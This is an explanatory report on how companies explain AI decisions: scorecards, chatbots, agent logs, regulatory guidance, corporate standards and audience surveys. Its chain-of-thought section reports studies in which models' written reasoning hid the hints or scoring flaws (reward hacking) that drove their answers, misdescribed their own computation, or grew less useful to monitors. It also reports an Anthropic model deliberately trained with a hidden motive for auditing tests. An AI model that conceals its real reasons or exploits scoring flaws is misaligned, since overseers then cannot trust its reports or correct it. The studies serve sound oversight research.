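Companies use language models for tasks that a scorecard can't do, such as summarizing a contract or answering a customer's email. These models write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Some companies build them into agents, which carry out a series of steps, such as opening files and sending messages, with little supervision. Scoring how much each word of a long document contributed to the answer would help few readers, so companies rely on other kinds of evidence.

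A chatbot can cite its sources. If the bank's chatbot tells the applicant that she has 30 days to appeal, it can link to the page of the bank's rules where she can check this. The link helps her verify the claim, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot got the claim from that page. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models with documents that it classed as "opposing" and found that the models often departed from the document they were supposed to follow. In 65% of cases, Claude Sonnet argued in its written reasoning that the document was misinformation before giving an unfaithful output. GPT-4o more often departed from the document without mentioning it. An employee who checked only that the answer came with a source would not notice either problem.

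A chatbot can also state how confident it is in an answer. The bank can test this by collecting the answers the chatbot rated 80% certain and checking whether about 80% were right. If they were, customers can tell how far to rely on an answer, though not what produced it.

A log of an agent's actions is the most solid evidence of what it did. Suppose an agent gathers an applicant's documents and drafts the refusal. The software around the model can record every file the agent opened, every search it ran and every message it sent. This record doesn't depend on the model's own account, so an auditor can use it to establish that the agent never opened the applicant's second payslip, but not why the agent skipped it.

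### Is the model's written reasoning the real reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This appears to be the explanation that companies promise. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, then asked again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They used six kinds of hints, including a user's suggestion, a supposed answer key in the question's data, and a visual pattern that marked one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint.

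*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Training that rewarded correct answers made reasoning more faithful, but the gains soon leveled off, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). When models learned in training to exploit a flaw in the scoring, their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

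Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This share depended little on the model's size. The reasoning acknowledged using a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but acknowledged following something the model had supposedly said earlier only 36% of the time.

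These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young got 75% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double Chen and colleagues' figure, probably in part because his hints were more explicit and his standard for acknowledging them was looser. Two ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 70% and 83%. A company therefore shouldn't quote a single percentage as if it were a fixed property of its model. But with every version of the test, researchers found a substantial share of cases in which the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

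Customers usually read the answer, but they can read the reasoning only if the company shows it. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Agents may be worse in this respect, because much of what influences them comes from files and emails they open themselves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and then asked for advice on matters like a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, as if an agent had looked it up. When the answer followed the user's preference, all 15 models were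 less likely to record a decision to do so in their reasoning if the information had come through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to record it if they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning is not enough to explain it unless someone verifies that reasoning. They require that the steps affect the answer, that the answer depend on them, that they include every critical cause, and that the reasoning be sound. In one of their examples, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined a rough estimate with exact addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school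 method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also had a language model classify 1,000 research papers that used written reasoning. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the main method or safety argument relied on the reasoning being faithful.

Some researchers think this standard is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A doctor may explain a diagnosis by the symptoms without mentioning that a colleague suggested it first, and the symptoms could still be her reasons. This is a fair point about hints that only prompt a model to think again, but it is less persuasive when the hint is a wrong answer that the model would not otherwise have given.

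OpenAI regards full faithfulness in a model's reasoning as "operationally hard or impossible to measure" and asks instead whether the reasoning helps a reader predict what the model did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 kinds of evaluation and found that reading the reasoning worked substantially better than reading only actions and answers in almost every setting, though it worked very poorly in a test of whether models were flattering the user. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's.

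A company can therefore use reasoning text to find problems, but not to show that there are none. If the reasoning behind a refused insurance claim mentions the claimant's nationality, the insurer has found a possible problem, but if it doesn't, the insurer can't conclude that nationality played no part. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between correct answers and faithful reasoning, so a correct answer doesn't mean the reasoning can be trusted. It also found that reasoning was less faithful to the answer when the model was more uncertain, so explanations for close decisions may be the least trustworthy.

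The insurer can do better by testing the explanation, as the bank tested its counterfactuals. It can change only the nationality in the file and run the model several times to see whether the result changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used experiments like this to check models' explanations and found many unfaithful ones without planting hints.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers are also trying to read the numbers inside a model, without relying on what it writes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two extra copies of the model. One turns a set of internal numbers into a sentence, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the sentence alone. Training rewards sentences that allow an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that such a sentence must contain much of what the numbers represented.

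To test the method, Anthropic used a model that it had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors uncovered the motive in less than 3% of attempts without the new tool and 12% to 15% with it, so even with the tool they failed more than four times out of five. Anthropic warns that the sentences can be wrong and sometimes include made-up details, and that the method takes too much computing power to run on every word of a long text. *Would this change your answer?* found that interpretability tools did not improve the explanations of a small reasoning model at all.

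These tools help developers investigate their own models. The bank in the loan example probably couldn't use them, because a company that rents a language model over the internet usually receives only the model's text output. The bank's supplier could use them, but the reasons in a refusal letter should not rest on this evidence alone.

### What a company can state faithfully today

A company can state what any of these systems is for, what information it receives, and how it performed in tests. What the company can truthfully say about a particular result depends on the type of system.

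| Type of system | What the company can state as fact | What it can offer only as an estimate or a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard or short list of rules | The whole calculation, and each fact's share against a named comparison | Why those facts predict the outcome |
| Complicated model using a table of facts | Which changes it has tested, and whether they reverse the result | How much each fact contributed |
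| Image model | Whether covering or altering part of the image changes the result | What the model detected in that part |
| Language model | Which documents it received, and whether they support the answer | Its written reasons for the answer |
| Agent | Which files it opened and which actions it took | Why it took them |

Many companies will combine these systems, and what they can explain will depend on which system makes the decision. If the bank has a language model read the application and decide, it can give the applicant only the model's own account of why it refused her. If a scorecard decides and the language model only writes the letter, the reasons exist before the letter does, so an employee can check the letter against them and correct it if it gives the wrong reason.

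## How much should be explained in which application?

How much a company should explain depends on how much harm a wrong result can do and whether anyone can undo it. It also depends on how far the system acts alone, whether the person can contest the result, how much time there is, and how familiar the use is.

A wrong loan refusal can mean a family loses a house, while a bad film suggestion wastes an evening at most. Whether anyone can undo the harm mainly affects when the explanation is needed. A bank that refuses someone by mistake can explain afterwards and then lend her the money. But if an AI agent deletes the only copy of a firm's customer records, explaining afterwards is of little use, so someone needs to be told before the deletion.

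A loan officer who uses an AI system's score to make a decision may catch a mistake before it affects the applicant, if the bank has given her enough information to notice it. If the system rejects applications without human review, the applicant is the first person who could notice a mistake, and needs to know the reasons for the rejection to do so.

Reasons are also more useful to someone who can contest the result. But a company often decides whether to offer an appeal, so it could abolish the appeal and then argue that nobody needs reasons any more. Where the harm is serious, the company should offer an appeal, and the lack of one doesn't excuse it from explaining.

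Time pressure limits how much explanation people can take in while using a system, but most of it can be given before or after. A nurse in an emergency ward has seconds to read a warning. She can learn in training how often the warnings are wrong, and the hospital can review a difficult case the next day. Familiarity mostly reduces the need for a general description. Most people already know roughly what a spam filter does. Mortgages are familiar too, but an applicant still needs to know why the lender turned her down.

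One rough way to judge how much an AI should explain is to ask what people would expect from a human in the same job. Few customers would want a written justification from a shop assistant who recommended a film, but many would want one from a bank manager who refused them a loan. IT Pro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* describes research by the UK's data protection regulator, in which members of the public generally expected explanations from AI just as they would from a person. They also wondered whether AI should have to meet a higher standard than people, who can have selfish motives.

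### Six types of explanation

That regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In May 2020, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the most detailed public method for choosing an explanation. The method has six types of explanation, shown here with invented examples for a rejected loan applicant.

| Type | What it tells people | What the bank might write |
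|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | "Compared with the average applicant, your debts lowered your score most." |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system and who can review the decision | "Our lending review team will reconsider your case within 14 days if you ask." |
| Data | What information the system used, and where it came from | "We used your application form and your credit record of 3 May." |
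| Fairness | What the company does against bias, and whether it treated this person equitably | "We changed only the sex on your application, and the result stayed the same." |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | "In last year's tests, 4% of refusals were mistakes." |
| Impact | What the decision may do to the person and to society | "This refusal will not appear on your credit record." |

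The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* further divides the types into process-based explanations, about how people designed and ran the system, and outcome-based ones, about a particular decision. A bank that says it tests its model for bias every quarter has given a process-based fairness explanation, but it has not shown that it treated a particular applicant fairly. A company whose model is hard to interpret may be tempted to offer only process-based explanations, because it can send everybody the same text.

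A company that follows the ICO's *Task 1* starts with rationale and responsibility, which the ICO thinks most explanations will need. It then considers the domain (the sector and setting) and the likely impact, and adds other types of explanation to match. It should record what it chose and why. The ICO wants companies to do this before they design or buy a system, which makes sense because a bank that has already bought a model nobody can interpret has few choices left.

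*What are the contextual factors?* adds data, urgency and audience to domain and impact. The ICO calls the domain perhaps the most important of the five. Criminal justice needs a fairness explanation because of the danger of bias, while medicine needs one about safety and performance. When a decision is urgent, people mostly want to know what will happen to them and whether the system is reliable, so explanations of impact and safety come before a detailed rationale. When the data describe behavior, such as spending, the rationale helps people change the result next time. Expert audiences can use more technical detail than the general public.

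In one of the ICO's examples, a tool that filters job applications has learned that people from certain boys' schools often reach highly paid positions, so it ranks women lower. The ICO says rejected applicants should get the rationale and the name of whoever is responsible. Because recruitment has a history of discrimination, they should also get a fairness explanation, and perhaps one about which data the tool used. For a system that helps a radiologist find cancer, the ICO puts explanations of safety and performance ahead of a fairness explanation, which may involve showing that the system is accurate for different groups of patients.

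The ICO also sets a minimum for trivial uses. An online shop doesn't need to say much about the safety of its product suggestions, but it should still explain the basic reasons for them and who is responsible. If a website shows advertisements for leadership jobs mainly to men, it should also give people an explanation about fairness. The ICO's minimum is stricter than ITI's position, which exempts some systems altogether.

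The method helps more with choosing the type of explanation than with deciding how much to explain. According to the ICO, a system that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer has a much lower "explanatory burden" than one that sorts patients in critical care. But most systems fall somewhere between the two, and the ICO admits that there is "no hard and fast rule" for judging impact. Two banks could therefore follow every step and still explain their decisions to applicants in very different amounts of detail.

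The ICO's advice on medical data is also doubtful. The ICO reasons that patients are less likely to disagree with a diagnosis based on genetic data because they can't easily change their genes. Whether patients can change the data has little to do with whether the diagnosis is right. Patients with asthma could not change their condition, but they would have had good reason to dispute the pneumonia model's low risk scores.

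Companies don't have to follow the method, which the ICO and the Turing Institute describe in *Part 2* as good practice and not a statutory code. The method is also under review because the Data (Use and Access) Act changed UK data protection law in 2025. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers, according to the government announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

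A binding text may replace some of the guidance. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). In November the journal Privacy Laws & Business was still reporting on what to expect from the code. The regulator has said its draft guidance of March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, will inform the code. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) that the draft requires "decision-specific information", so a company could not just repeat its privacy notice. If that requirement survives, a bank that gives only process-based explanations will struggle to comply.

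### How Microsoft and SAP set the level

In version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft (2022) turned its broad principle of transparency into three goals for its product teams.

| Goal | Which systems it covers | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| T1: intelligibility for decisions | Systems whose output is meant to inform decisions by or about people | Identify who decides and whom they decide about. Design the system so that both groups can understand its purpose, interpret its behavior and stay aware of the risk of overreliance. Test whether they can interpret it. |
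| T2: communication | All AI systems | Publish the system's capabilities, intended uses, limitations and evidence of accuracy. Review this every year and whenever uses, functions or test results change. |
| T3: disclosure | Systems that imitate a human in conversation, unless that is obvious, and systems that produce realistic images, audio or video | Tell people what type of AI system they are dealing with. Label images, audio and video intended for use elsewhere. Test whether people were informed. |

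T1 would help a loan applicant the most. Unlike many company principles, it covers the person a decision is about, and it requires a team to check whether she can interpret the result "reasonably well". The team chooses the test and sets a standard for release. If the system falls short, the team must agree with its reviewers on a plan to manage the gap, but the goal doesn't require them to delay the release. T1 also doesn't entitle the applicant to the reasons for the decision about her. Microsoft recommends tools that show how each fact affects the system's behavior, but doesn't require them.

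These goals depend on what a system is for. Microsoft judges how severe the possible harm is in a separate "Sensitive Uses" review. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* lists the grounds for this review: a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. Microsoft handled more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 30% of them involved agents or similar forms of autonomy.

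Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. As it explains in *Responsible AI in 2026*, the new version has core requirements that always apply and others for particular scenarios. It treats models, platforms and applications separately, and distinguishes developing AI from deploying it. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an internal tool directs them to the relevant requirements. This is a practical way to vary explanations with the application. But Microsoft appears not to have published the full text, so outsiders can't tell whether teams must still test their systems on the people affected.

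The German business software company SAP starts from risk. In its design guidance, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the scope and content of an explanation depend on which of three levels an internal assessment gives the use:

- SAP forbids "redline" uses such as social scoring and deliberate discrimination, so no explanation could make them acceptable.
- High-risk uses include recruitment, healthcare and automated decisions. They need a high degree of transparency and repeated internal and external audits, and a team must submit them to SAP's ethics committee before starting development.
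- Standard or low-risk uses include chatbots that answer common questions and tools that summarize documents. Here the team considers what each kind of user will expect and collects feedback on which explanations help.

SAP's examples leave much to the committee's judgment. SAP lists "processing personal information" as high risk and "personalized learning suggestions" as low risk, though such suggestions presumably require personal information. Read literally, the high-risk list would also cover a film recommender that uses someone's viewing history.

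SAP is more specific about order, saying that an explanation should cover what happened, then why, then how, and finally what would happen if something were different. Users see a short version first and can open more detail. Someone refused a loan would first learn of the refusal and the main reason, and could then look up the calculation and what difference a smaller debt would have made. This order would suit most applications, whatever their risk.

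### Four applications compared

The table applies these considerations to a film recommender, a loan refusal, a tool that ranks medical scans by urgency, and an agent that changes software.

| Application | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | That suggestions depend on viewing history, and how to turn this off | One line, such as "because you watched two heist films" | How to remove a film from the history |
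| Loan refusal | That AI takes part, what data it uses and who can review the result | For the loan officer, the score, the main factors and the system's known weaknesses | For the applicant, the main reasons, a change that would have reversed the result, and how to get a review |
| Scan ranking | For the hospital, error rates by type of scan and patient; for patients, a general notice | For the radiologist, the urgency level, the waiting time and a warning about unusual scans | For the hospital, a record of ranks and delays; for a patient harmed by a delay, the tool's part in it |
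| Software agent | What it may read and change, and which actions need approval | Each action as it happens, and a request for approval before anything irreversible | A list of changes, test results and failures, and how to undo the changes |

The film service can explain very little because a viewer can ignore a bad suggestion. One line is still useful, since it can show her that the cartoons her grandchildren watched are shaping her suggestions, and she can then remove them from her viewing history. That line should also be true. If the service promoted a film because it had produced it, "because you watched two heist films" would mislead her.

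The loan applicant needs much more explanation, some of it before the decision. In *The principles to follow*, the ICO says organizations should tell people about an AI-assisted decision before making it. An applicant who knows which records the bank will use can correct an old address or a repaid debt still listed as owed. After a refusal, the rationale matters most, because she can use it to challenge a mistake or change her finances before she applies again.

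The greatest danger with the medical tool is that it wrongly ranks an urgent scan as routine. The tool raises no alarm about that scan, so nothing prompts the radiologist to ask for an explanation. Highlighting suspicious areas on the scans it ranks as urgent doesn't help this patient. Error rates therefore matter more here than reasons for individual rankings, especially how often the tool gives an urgent scan a low rank. The hospital can also set a maximum wait so that a radiologist eventually reads every scan. If the delay still harms the patient, she should learn that a tool set the order and who decided to rely on it.

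The agent fits the ICO's method least well, because changing software isn't usually a decision about a particular person. Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a fault in the payment system. If the agent introduces a new fault, the shop might charge thousands of customers twice. The programmer can restore the old code if the shop keeps earlier versions, but she can't take back an email sent to those customers, so she needs most of the information before the agent acts.

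Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which carries out office tasks, shows its actions in the conversation and needs explicit approval for sensitive ones. Microsoft's Browse with Copilot lets users watch each step and take over. A request for approval is useful only if it describes the consequences. "Delete 4,000 customer records, no backup exists" would make a programmer stop, while the name of the command might not. After the agent has acted, the programmer should rely more on its log than on its own explanation of why it acted.

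A company can't defend a missing record by saying that its AI agent acted alone. Richard Nevinson said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" with UK data protection rules (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The company chose how much freedom to give the agent, so it could also have kept the record.

### Are the reasons worth what they cost?

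A company might want to know whether explanations are worth what they cost. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 loans a year and 4% of the refusals are wrong. If the bank gives no reasons, 5% of the 400 wronged applicants appeal successfully. If it gives reasons, 30% do, so it corrects 120 mistakes instead of 20. If each correction is worth €500, the 100 extra corrections are worth €50,000. Giving reasons costs €2 per refusal, or €20,000, which leaves a gain of €30,000.

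Suppose 40% of film suggestions are bad, and giving reasons again helps viewers correct an extra 25% of the bad ones. Each correction saves the viewer a few seconds, worth perhaps five cents.

| | Loan refusals | Film suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong results | 400 | 4,000 |
| Extra corrections because of reasons | 100 | 1,000 |
| Value of each correction | €500 | €0.05 |
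| Total benefit | €50,000 | €50 |
| Cost at €2 per result | €20,000 | €20,000 |

The film service would spend €20,000 on written explanations to gain €50, even though its system makes ten times as many mistakes. If it can generate one-line explanations automatically for a tenth of a cent each, the cost falls to €10 and they become worthwhile. So the service should give a short automatic reason rather than pay someone to write a careful one.

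These figures are invented, and the result for loans depends heavily on them. If only 1.6% of refusals were wrong, the benefit would just equal the cost. The calculation also leaves out appeals by people whom the bank was right to refuse. If reasons led a tenth of those 9,600 applicants to appeal, at €30 per review, the reviews would cost €28,800 and use up nearly all the gain. But it also leaves out the benefit to some of these applicants of learning how to qualify next time.

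The bank pays for the letters, but much of the €500 goes to the applicants. A bank that counted only its own money might therefore find that giving reasons costs more than it brings in, even when the total benefit to everyone exceeds the cost. This is one argument for not leaving the decision entirely to the bank.

A more basic problem is that the calculation counts an explanation only if it leads to a correction. Suppose the bank improves its model until 1% of refusals are wrong. Giving reasons would then correct 25 more mistakes, worth €12,500, but would still cost €20,000. By this calculation the bank should stop giving reasons, even though 25 people would then go without loans they deserved.

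The sum also leaves out the value of reasons to an applicant whom the bank was right to refuse. The bank has still used her personal data to make a decision that may affect where she lives, and without reasons she can't judge whether it treated her fairly. We expect a court to give reasons to a guilty defendant, even one with no hope of winning an appeal. The ICO similarly writes that the main aim of explaining a decision is to justify the result to the person whose interests it affects.

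It seems better to treat the main reasons as the minimum explanation for any decision this important, and to use the cost-benefit calculation to decide what else the bank might offer. If the bank instead put a price on being told why and added it to the benefits, the answer would depend on the price somebody picked, and a high enough cost would still outweigh the applicant's claim. Suppose a phone call with a loan officer costs €25 and would raise the share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal successfully from 30% to 50%. Calling all 10,000 refused applicants would cost €250,000 and correct 80 more mistakes, worth €40,000. The bank could reasonably send everyone the letter and call only the people who ask.

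## Who needs to know what?

A letter with the main reasons for a refusal can help a loan applicant, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from it and would need records that would overwhelm the applicant. In the case of the woman whose bank refused her a loan mainly because of her debts, at least five audiences might want an explanation.

| Audience | What the bank might tell them | What they could do with it |
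|---|---|---|
| The applicant | "Compared with the average applicant, your debts lowered your score most. We used a debt ratio of 45%. Call this number by 30 June for a review." | Correct a wrong figure, ask for a review, or reduce her debts before applying again |
| The loan officer | The score, the main factors, and the kinds of applicant for whom the model is unreliable | Follow the score, question it or overrule it |
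| The bank's model team | The inputs and scores of thousands of applicants, and who later repaid | Find faults and fix them |
| An outside auditor | Error rates for different groups, and a chance to test the model | Check whether the bank discriminates and whether its letters are true |
| The general public | What data the model uses, how many people it refuses, and how often a review reverses the result | Decide whether to apply, or argue about whether banks should use such models |

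Suppose a loan applicant's debt ratio was 45% only because a credit agency still listed a car loan she had paid off. She is the person most likely to notice the error, but only if the bank tells her the figure. Knowing that the model is right 96% of the time would not help her, because she still wouldn't know whether she was among the other 4%.

The loan officer could catch the same mistake if she knew that credit records take two months to show a repayment, because she would then ask for a recent bank statement. An explanation of how the developer trained the model would not prompt her to ask for one.

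The model team can rarely tell from one refusal whether something is wrong with the system. But if 300 applicants complain about repaid loans, the team can look for a fault in the data it receives from the agency. The sentence about debts in the applicant's letter is useless to the team, which already has the full calculation.

An auditor needs to choose her own sample of refused applications rather than rely on cases the bank picks for her. She also needs to run invented applicants through the model, such as pairs who differ only in sex. This takes more access than a bank would give the public. The public has no use for an applicant's debt ratio, and publishing it would violate the applicant's privacy.

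### What people want to do and what they know

A person's role is only a rough guide to what explanation she needs. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that designers should consider separately what someone wants to do with an explanation and what she already knows. They list seven objectives she might have: to improve a model, check that it follows the rules, decide what to do with its output, justify a decision to someone else, find out how a company uses her data, learn about the subject, or contest a decision.

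Several audiences can share an objective. The applicant who reports her repaid car loan is finding a fault in the model, a task that earlier frameworks mostly assigned to developers. The person refused may want to contest a decision, and so may a lawyer or an activist acting on behalf of many people.

Suresh and colleagues also reject a single scale from novice to expert and instead distinguish three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge from study, practical knowledge of how to use tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can be about machine learning, the subject of the data (here, lending), or the surrounding society. An applicant who is an accountant may understand debt ratios better than the loan officer does but know nothing about machine learning.

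They would consider an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it left out why the data look as they do. One of their examples is redlining, the American practice of denying loans to people in certain neighborhoods, often Black ones. It is reasonable to ask a bank to include this background in what it publishes about its model. In a refusal letter, a paragraph of housing history would make it harder for applicants to find a wrong figure in their application.

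The bank can't know what each applicant knows before it writes to her, so it still has to start from roles. But it can ask what she wants to do. A web page could let her choose between "one of these figures is wrong", "I want someone to look at this again" and "I want to qualify next time", and give different information for each.

### Explanations that stayed inside the company

An early study found that companies' explanations of AI went mostly to engineers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organizations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The others described how their organizations used explanations of individual results. Engineers mostly used them to check a model before releasing it. The paper summarizes eight uses, of which five served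 engineers, three served other staff (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators), and none served the person the model was judging.

One organization in the study explained credit models for banks and other lenders, using Shapley values to divide each score among the model's inputs. Loan officers could see the explanations, and customer support staff could use them to answer questions, but applicants did not see them. Bhatt and colleagues give an example of such an explanation: "55% of the decision was decided by your age". An engineer could investigate this, and an applicant, though unable to change her age, might well ask why the bank was using it.

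The interviewees gave other reasons for keeping explanations inside their organizations. Explanations often contradicted what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had picked up an accidental pattern. Some took too long to compute, and some could reveal private data. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept returning the same few unusual drivers, whoever the customer was.

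These interviews predate today's chatbots. Most of the organizations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, whose members had already committed to its principles, so if anything, one would expect them to have explained more to outsiders than other organizations did.

### What users of generative AI say is missing

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of audiences. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers (who work on or advise on AI rules). Respondents rated the importance of 13 transparency features and said whether an AI tool they had recently or regularly used provided each one.

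Users might see six of the features while using the tool: a label saying that the output comes from AI, a plain-language explanation, a confidence indicator, limits on what to use the tool for, sources, and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model). The other seven concerned how the company governs the system: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, comparisons with other systems, privacy information, and a way to complain or ask for a review.

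Smith and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. They then subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available, excluding anyone who didn't know whether it was. If a feature scored 80 for importance and half of those who answered yes or no said they had it, the gap would be 30.

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
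| Average importance of the 13 features | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Average gap | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

The average gaps in the table come from the note to one of the paper's charts, which also gives the averages for importance and availability. The paper's text gives slightly different gaps of 35, 17 and 22. End-users have by far the largest gap in both sets.

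All three groups considered the features about equally important, so lower expectations don't explain why builders are more satisfied. The groups differ in which features they think they have. Some features may be missing from the tools end-users use, while others may be present but hard to find. Smith and colleagues can't separate these causes because they asked people what was available and did not inspect the tools. Most end-users had never heard of system cards or model cards, the documents that describe an AI product or model, even though anyone can read the published ones. This suggests that difficulty finding information is part of the problem. End-users who had heard of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

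The survey is also relevant to promises like Telia's, which a company could keep by disclosing only that it uses AI. About a third of policymakers chose knowing that an output is AI-generated as one of the two things that matter most when they use AI tools, compared with only 13% to 15% of end-users and builders. Accuracy and privacy ranked highest in all three groups. But people who open a chatbot already know that they are using AI. The label could be more useful to a customer who may not know that her phone company uses AI to check her credit.

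End-users in a focus group similarly wanted sources and confidence scores so that they could judge whether an answer was accurate. They also wanted to know who kept their prompts and why. One participant asked of the companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" Nothing in an individual answer can settle that question, so Smith and colleagues argue that end-users need information about the company as well as the output.

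### The same person wants different things

People's priorities also changed with the task. Everyone first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, and chose the three most useful features from those offered. End-users then imagined asking about a headache that had lasted more than four hours. The share who chose usage limits rose from 12% to 44%.

The higher stakes probably explain part of this rise, but the wording of the options changed too. In the north pole scenario, the statement of limits said to use the system only for "educational study support", which is hardly relevant to someone who wants to find the pole. In the headache scenario, it said not to use the system for diagnosis and to consult a medical professional, so some people may have chosen it because it was better advice.

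In their second task, builders chose a model for a customer chatbot. The share who chose at least one governance feature, such as an audit or information about training data, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers' choices changed much less. Their second task was to imagine asking a chatbot about transparency standards, so they were still judging an answer, as in the north pole task, while builders were now judging a product.

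This supports Suresh and colleagues' view that people's needs depend on their goals. The three groups wanted similar things from transparency, and people wanted different things when their task changed. But roles still mattered. Even for the north pole question, 72% of end-users chose sources, compared with 48% of builders. The main comparisons are between roles, so they don't show whether builders found more of the features because of their jobs or their knowledge.

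The survey supports Bhatt and colleagues less directly. Both found that transparency serves the people who build AI better than the people who use it, but the reasons seem to differ. Most of the organizations Bhatt and colleagues interviewed used their explanations only internally, whereas developers publish system cards that most end-users don't know exist. Companies that keep their explanations internal have to release something, but those that already publish system cards could release much more without helping many users.

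The sample limits how far these results generalize. About two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States or South Africa, nearly two-thirds were under 35, and only 12 lived in the poorest group of countries. All respondents spoke English. The end-users came mainly from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and the policymakers came largely through the researchers' contacts, so the groups may differ in more than their roles. They may also have had different tools in mind. The figure for the availability of independent audits excludes the roughly 30% of respondents who could not say whether audits were available.

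Most importantly for the bank, nobody in the survey answered as someone refused a loan. The questions were about tools that people choose to use. A refused applicant can't switch tools as a chatbot user can, and would probably care more about reasons and a review than about sources. Only 8% of end-users included a way to complain or ask for a review in their three choices for the headache question, but we can infer little from that about what they would want after a refusal.

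### How standards divide the audience

Several standards bodies have tried to turn "appropriate to the audience" into something a company can follow. The most specific attempt is a standard from IEEE, a professional association for engineers, which sets separate transparency levels for each audience. *IEEE P7001*, a 2021 paper by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, describes the draft, which covers robots as well as software such as loan recommendation systems. The draft names five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each audience has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

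For users of a robot, level 1 is a manual that explains how it will behave in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive version of the manual. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 "what would you do if...?" The draft left level 5 undefined. In lending, level 3 would be the reasons for a refusal, and level 4 would be a tool that shows how a smaller debt would have affected the decision. For accident investigators, the scale runs from a simple recording device to a log of the robot's reasons, with tools for reading it.

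The company chooses a level of transparency for each audience according to the risk. Winfield and colleagues use an imaginary talking teddy bear as an example. Parents get a manual and an interactive guide, investigators get a data log, and the general public gets only an announcement from the bear that it is a robot.

This is much easier to check than a promise of "appropriate" transparency, because an inspector can see whether the log exists. But under the draft, a system complied if it reached level 1 for just one audience. A bank that gave its loan officers a manual could presumably have claimed compliance while telling applicants nothing. Winfield and colleagues warn that stating only that a system complies would be misleading, and say that a company should report its level for every audience.

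The final version, IEEE 7001-2021, kept the five audiences and five levels, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The five audiences don't include the person a decision is about. A rejected applicant would have to count as a user, though she may never have used the system, or as a member of the public, though she needs to know far more than a bystander.

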